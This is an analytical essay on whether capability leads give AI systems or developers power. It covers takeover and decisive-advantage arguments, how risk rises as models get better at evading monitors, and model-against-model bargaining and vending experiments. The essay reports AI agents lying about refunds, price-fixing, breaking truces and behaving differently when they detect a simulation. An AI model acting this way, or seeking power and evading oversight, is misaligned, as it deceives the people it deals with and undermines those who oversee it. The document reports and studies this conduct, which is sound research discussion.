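Dominance would change this result, because if the defender's model reliably finds every flaw the attacker's model can find, and the defender repairs them first, the attacker has none left to exploit. A defender whose model is only better on average may miss a kind of flaw that the attacker's model is good at finding. Mythos may have such a weakness, since an earlier Claude model beat it on one class of flaw in Semgrep's tests.

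### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a far more capable AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined this as having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026).

The argument starts from AI that is good at AI research. Such a system helps to build a better one, which does the next round of research faster, and so on. The leader enters this period of rapid progress before its rivals do. If capability doubles at a steady rate for both sides, then

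leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A leader with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every year, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. At ratios like these, the value of r hardly matters. The leader could then use its advantage to stop its rivals from catching up, which would make a lead of a few months permanent.

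Bostrom thought this outcome was much more likely if the period of rapid progress lasted days or weeks rather than decades, because several projects could go through a slow transition at the same time. The argument depends heavily on how fast capability can grow. It also assumes that the leader can turn research ability into control over the physical world before governments and rivals respond.

### Can a modest lead be enough?

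Many people reject Bostrom's scenario because sudden jumps in technology are rare. They expect steady progress spread across many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed such a future for the sake of argument, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

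Kokotajlo argues from historical examples. Iron-hulled steamships made the world's best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had an Elo rating about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which means roughly a 90% chance of winning a war against it. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. Technology projects sometimes have leads of that length. The Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the American project.

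The war comparison is weaker than it looks, because an army from 1939 needed fuel, steel and spare parts in quantities that the economy of 1910 could hardly have supplied.

Kokotajlo also answers the objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leading project keeps another 12 a year secret, and the runner-up keeps 10. After three years the leader can use 336 innovations and the runner-up 330. The leader is ahead of everyone despite producing about a tenth of the total, and the gap keeps growing. But the runner-up gains 110 innovations a year, so it will reach 336 in about 20 days. The model shows that one project can stay ahead, but not that it can get years ahead.

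Kokotajlo later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake, and he never produced the improved version he had planned. One weak step is assuming that leads will last as long in calendar time when progress speeds up. A lead in time is the number of innovations the follower lacks, divided by the rate at which it gains them. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, a follower that was a year behind can make up the same gap in about five weeks. The lead stays long only if the leader's secrets are what make its research faster, because then the follower doesn't speed up until it has them too.

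The opposing view, which its supporters often trace to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that the runners-up will be nearly as capable as the leader and can combine against it. In the contest formula, a value of r high enough to make a small lead decisive also makes a small alliance decisive. If r is 10, a leader that is 20% stronger than each of two followers beats either of them 86% of the time. But if the followers can add their strengths together, they are 1.67 times as strong as the leader and win more than 99% of the time.

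Allies' strengths do not always add up, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move in a single game against him. Kokotajlo expects alliances between AI projects to be difficult because progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That reason is weaker now that AI does much of the research. Allies can also share copies of a finished model, which they can't do with a talented researcher.

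A project that stays secret and sells nothing also has less money for chips, electricity and other companies' technology than a rival that sells its products. Kokotajlo replies that investors or governments can support a project for years, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind. Developers have also compromised by selling access to a model without revealing how they made it. So far, this has not kept rivals far behind. The three-month lag of the best open-weight model is close to the 0.3 years in Kokotajlo's argument, but that argument requires industry and weapons, not just AI, to advance at 100 times their historical pace.

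### Leads that pay for themselves

Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, asks whether a lead could grow through ordinary economic processes. In a "decisive economic advantage", an early lead in AI produces more income, the leader reinvests it, and the gap widens until no realistic policy would let the follower close it.

The model has two economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in computer hardware. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has ended. The gaps, measured in logarithms, then change each year as follows:

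change in quality gap = λ_x × (quality gap) + β × (use gap)

change in use gap = ρ × (quality gap) + λ_z × (use gap)

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much a developer learns from wide use of its AI, and ρ how much better AI leads to wider use. Both gaps shrink to nothing if

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λs (0.0625) is greater than the product of β and ρ (0.005), so the follower catches up. In the "development flywheel" example, both λs are −0.2, so either gap would halve every three and a half years on its own. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and their product (0.81) is greater than the product of the λs (0.04). The lead therefore grows, even though AI is not improving itself and the follower copies quickly.

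A shortage of hardware slows this process but can protect the leader, which has more income to spend on chips and data centres.

Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of between 3 and 24 months. The gap tended to close in about 21% of the runs. In about 51%, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining 28%, the gap tended to grow but was still small after 20 years, with the leader about 30% richer on average. Longer head starts hardly changed how often gaps grew, but mainly made a growing gap more likely to reach 100-fold.

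These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not odds for the real world. The most important value is λ_x, which is positive if better AI makes further improvement faster. Sytsma drew it uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight had self-improving AI by construction. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI. Roughly 78% of all runs with self-improving AI reached the gap, compared with about 5% of those without it, so extreme dominance through reinvestment alone is possible in this model but rare. The result therefore supports Bostrom's emphasis on self-improvement more than the overall figure suggests.

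Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and learning prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but only 12% of cases with it. Acting earlier helped. With self-improving AI, the strongest restrictions worked about a quarter of the time if the follower applied them early enough.

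The model favours the leader by assuming that AI can completely replace human workers, that AI stays under control, and that there are only two sides, so followers can't form an alliance. It also assumes that the forces helping the follower catch up don't get stronger as the gap widens, although a country that falls far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that adding this effect would turn some growing gaps into large but limited ones. The model also measures income rather than power, and a much richer country can't necessarily force a poorer one to obey, particularly if the poorer one has nuclear weapons.

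### One skill may be enough

A system does not need to be better at everything to gain power. Many plans work only if every step succeeds, so the weakest skill limits the result. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and a model has a 90% chance of completing four of them but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth. Compare two possible successors:

| | Four easier steps | Hardest step | Whole plan |
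|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% each | 1% | 0.7% |
| Successor A | 99% each | 1% | 1.0% |
| Successor B | 85% each | 90% | 47% |

Successor A strictly dominates the older model but is hardly more likely to carry out the plan. Successor B does worse on four of the five steps, so it doesn't dominate the older model, but it is about 70 times as likely to carry out the plan. Anyone worried about power should therefore look for new skills that complete a dangerous set, even in a model that has got worse at other tasks.

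Some skills can also help a system get what it lacks. A system that is very good at breaking into computers could steal money, computing power and passwords, and use them for tasks it couldn't do before. Bostrom listed six such skills: hacking, persuasion, strategy, technological research, economic productivity and improving AI.

AI developers take hacking seriously as a route to power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Amodei has access to unreleased models, and outsiders can't easily check his forecast. Franzen is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. A gap in hacking ability matters under either view, because greater hacking ability adds to the power of whoever directs the system.

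### What better skills can't replace

A system could also be better than its rivals at everything and still have little power. It needs computing power to run, and a rival with more of it can make up for a weaker model. If a program can check the answers, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts but has enough computing power for 100 of them is more likely to solve a problem than one that succeeds on 60% but can make only one attempt.

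A system's power also depends on money, access and legal authority. A model can draft a contract, but a person or a company has to sign it. To control a bank account or a power station, a system needs access as well as understanding, though it may be able to get that access by bypassing security or persuading somebody to help. A government can also order a company to switch a model off.

A large capability gap has sometimes led to power and sometimes not. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban but failed to keep the group out of power in Afghanistan after 20 years of war. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and helped destroy the Aztec empire within about two years. Steel and horses gave the Spanish an edge in battle, but they also needed many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. An AI system that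 started with few resources would also need other people's help, which is why persuasion belongs on Bostrom's list.

AI companies act as if they need both a capability lead and computing resources. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin lists Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power among the company's questionable actions. Amodei called the deals ordinary business and argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if its models are at the frontier. If that is right, relative capability gives a company influence over its competitors and over the rules, even if nobody uses a model to attack anyone. But the same reasoning would justify almost any developer in racing to stay ahead, even though not all of them can lead.

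### When safety depends on limited capability

The main reason to think that current models won't seize power may be that they aren't capable of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. It gives several reasons, including that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

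Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

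It matters a great deal which of these reasons keeps the risk low. In simplified form,

risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable enough, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

For example, invented probabilities of 10%, 1% and 50% multiply to a risk of 0.05%. If later releases raise the middle value, which represents capability, to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%. That is 50 times as high, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. A developer that relies on limited capability therefore has to replace that protection as its models improve.

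Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's report also lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited requires an upper bound on what it can do, and evaluators are finding it hard to provide one. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper bound. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic did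 not adequately support its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy, so the claim relied largely on a survey of 16 employees.

By the summer, the margin had narrowed further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

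These judgements also go out of date quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, 97 days after the date of the models it covered. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, the longest ones would have grown by about 85% in those 97 days. A verdict of "low risk because of limited capability" therefore applies only to the models the evaluators considered, and each more capable release needs a new one.

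A new verdict should compare the model with the defences it would face. Suppose a developer keeps the same monitoring system while each new model becomes 20% better at evading it. If the two start equal and r is 2, the model's chance of evading the monitor rises from 50% to 86% after five releases. The developer can also improve the monitor, perhaps by using newer models to run it, but must then show that those models are reliable monitors. The verdict should depend on whether the release has gained in the few skills that would let it escape control, because a higher average score or a loss on an unrelated task is weak evidence about this contest.

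Outsiders need evidence to check a developer's claims about what its models can do, but keeping that evidence secret helps the developer protect its lead. Anthropic said it had redacted evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace because it included information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions may have kept rivals from narrowing the gap, but they also gave the public less reason to trust the company's account of its models' capabilities.

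## What happens when stronger and weaker models compete?

When AI models bargain with each other, the stronger one usually gets better terms. Researchers have studied bargaining more than other contests between models, partly because the final price shows how much each side gained. In longer contests between simulated businesses, newer models have sometimes lost to older ones.

### A market for employees' belongings

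Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. They learned which market was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

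Because a lottery assigned the models in the mixed markets, differences between Opus and Haiku users there probably come from the models:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
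| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Opus users clearly made more deals, but the effect on the chance of selling a given item just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

The price differences are about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 5.7 per person in each market, so better prices alone would be worth roughly $15 to an Opus user.

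The price estimates are less reliable than the deal counts because the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. That would still benefit its users, but the advantage would come from finding better deals rather than from bargaining.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. But 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference. If two thirds of people really preferred the Opus results, a sample of this size would show a significant difference only about 38% of the time.

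The participants could compare their results from all four markets. A real customer would see only one result, so they would be even less likely to notice that a better agent could have got a better price.

### How the stronger side wins

In *Project Deal*, nobody could calculate exactly how much each side gained, because that depends on how much people valued their things. Other researchers avoid this problem by giving the agents fixed limits. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. OpenAI's o3 had the strongest overall results on price and GPT-3.5 the weakest. Among six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, larger models generally got better prices in both roles.

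Researchers measured the cost of an unequal match by having DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself, then replacing one side with a weaker model. For the same goods, the weaker models received 7 to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 as sellers and paid 1 to 2% more as buyers. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the normal price, a 14% lower price cuts its profit by 70%.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Five models played both roles against each other and themselves, with the same 600 listings for each of the 25 pairings. The seller had a secret minimum price s and the buyer a secret maximum b. If they agreed on a price p between the two, the seller's share of the gain was

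(p − s) / (b − s)

and the buyer got the rest. With a minimum of $60, a maximum of $100 and a price of $90, the seller gets 75% of the $40 gain. The table shows each model's average share in the deals it made:

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 42% |
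| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 41% |

Every model did better as a seller than as a buyer, probably because the seller named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price quickly enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got the smallest share and reached the fewest agreements. With only five models, though, the tournament can't separate the effect of bargaining style from other differences between the models.

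In 200 of the listings, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so at least one side would lose money on any deal. Both agents had instructions to refuse such deals. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The seller never agreed to a loss when o3 played both sides. A stronger model can therefore take more than its share of the gain from a trade, and can also push a weaker one into a loss.

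o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles in the tournament, but Zhu and colleagues found that its deal rate was below average at every budget level in their experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the tournament's prompts included bargaining advice, such as how to make an opening offer and when to concede. As a buyer, o3 also broke its budget more often than the older GPT-4o mini, at a rate of 2.73% compared with 0.36%.

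Results can also depend on the opponent's quirks. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 13 agents on the same 1,800 cases against a simulated opponent with fixed rules. The leading agents closed nearly all the deals that could benefit both sides, but differed in how much of the gain they won. This method would suit comparing successive releases, since both would face the same opponent, but it can't show how a rival would change its own strategy or model in response.

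### A larger total or a larger share?

A better bargainer can gain by increasing the total profit or by taking more of it, and only taking more makes the other side poorer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) separates the two in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller produces goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They negotiate a quantity and a payment, and the total profit depends on the quantity.

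When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the companies' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the highest possible combined profit, compared with 91.0% for older baseline models. The baseline models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did.

The flagships took longer to agree, however, and most versions of the experiment reduced the profit with each extra round. A profit agreed in round n was multiplied by δ^(n−1), where δ was between 0.4 and 0.9. With δ at 0.7, a deal in the third round was worth 49% of its full value. After this reduction, the flagships kept 65.3% of the possible profit and the baseline models 65.4%, so the flagships' advantage disappeared. Real exchanges between AI agents take seconds, so delay would usually reduce profit less than it did in the experiment.

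To see how models of unequal strength divide the profit, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The table shows the buyer's share:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5 mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 took a larger share of the profit than GPT-5 mini would have against the same opponent, whether selling or buying. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 took 65% of the profit as the seller and 52% as the buyer. It also held out longer as a seller than GPT-5 mini did.

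This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining style can outweigh capability. But they rank models by each company's own tiers, so Qwen3-Max may be less capable than the other two flagships. Comparing models with similar scores on a common scale, such as the ECI, would help separate the two explanations.

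The choice of model also explains little about the outcome of any single negotiation. The four factors in the main analysis, including the model's tier, together account for 7% of the variation in total profit and 15% of the variation in how the two sides divided it. A better model's advantage would therefore show mainly over many deals.

### Can instructions make up for a weaker model?

In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who did this received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less, and sellers who did so weren't significantly more likely to sell.

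In the supply-chain experiment, by contrast, one setting in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, the buyer got about 67% of the profit when delay cost the seller more, and about 26% when it cost the buyer more. That is a difference of about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 between the buyer's best and worst combinations of models.

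These results are compatible because an instruction to bargain hard is private advice about style, while the supply-chain prompts gave both agents information about how much each side would lose by waiting. A company can tell its agent to act as if it could wait forever, but the other side has no reason to believe that it can.

A direct test would repeat the lottery with carefully tuned instructions for Haiku and ordinary ones for Opus. If Haiku's users then did as well as Opus's, a company could overcome this kind of capability gap by tuning its instructions instead of buying a better model, at least until its rivals tuned theirs too.

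### A model against its predecessor

Most of these experiments compare large and small models from about the same period, such as Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues included GPT-3.5 alongside much later OpenAI models, but the gap between them is far wider than the one between successive releases.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has set a model against its immediate predecessor in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model deals with unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests for a simulated year. The model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

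In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 lost there to its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and to GPT-5.5. It also did much worse than Opus 4.7 in the solo version. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and paid honest ones about twice as much. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged much more for Coke than its competitors did and didn't lower the price even when sales stopped.

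Part of the loss may come from too much reasoning. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often and may have lost useful details. It did much better at the next lower effort setting, but still did worse than Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 also behaved more honestly. Andon Labs had caught earlier Claude models lying about refunds and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It found Opus 4.8 doing neither, although the model still took part in price-fixing. Honesty may have cost it some profit, but can't explain why it paid scammers or left its machine empty. Running it again with a warning about scams and a reminder to restock would show whether it had lost these skills or only failed to use them.

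The next month, the newer Claude Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It wasn't a weak model in general, since it had the best result so far on the company's Blueprint-Bench test. The Arena result comes from only five runs, and more runs could change the order if the balances were close.

A model's willingness to break agreements can also affect who wins. In a later contest among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

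The set-up may encourage such behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests, quotes instructions from an earlier Arena contest that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Some models also detected that they were in a simulation, and might behave differently with real customers. A win in the Arena is therefore evidence of greater capability only if the rivals were equally likely to cheat.

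### Do the gains build up?

In the bargaining experiments, an agent can't use its winnings from one negotiation to get a better model or more computing power for the next. The experiments therefore test the first step of the argument about power, that greater capability brings in more resources, but not whether reinvesting those resources widens the lead. The stakes in *Project Deal* were also low, and the other bargaining experiments used no real money.

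Vending-Bench comes closer, because a model can spend its profits on more stock during the simulated year. But the model can't use the money to improve itself, and each run starts with the same balance.

Researchers could test for compounding by having two models trade for many rounds under two sets of rules. In one version, each side would keep its original model and start every round with the same budget. In the other, the models could spend their winnings on longer reasoning or a stronger model. If the better model's gain per round grew only when it could reinvest, that would be evidence of compounding. A steady gain of $15 a round would put it $150 ahead after ten rounds without any compounding.

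The experiment should also let the losing side switch to a better model, as a customer in a real market could. Switching would close the gap, but people switch only if they know they are losing, and Haiku's users in *Project Deal* rated their deals as fair.
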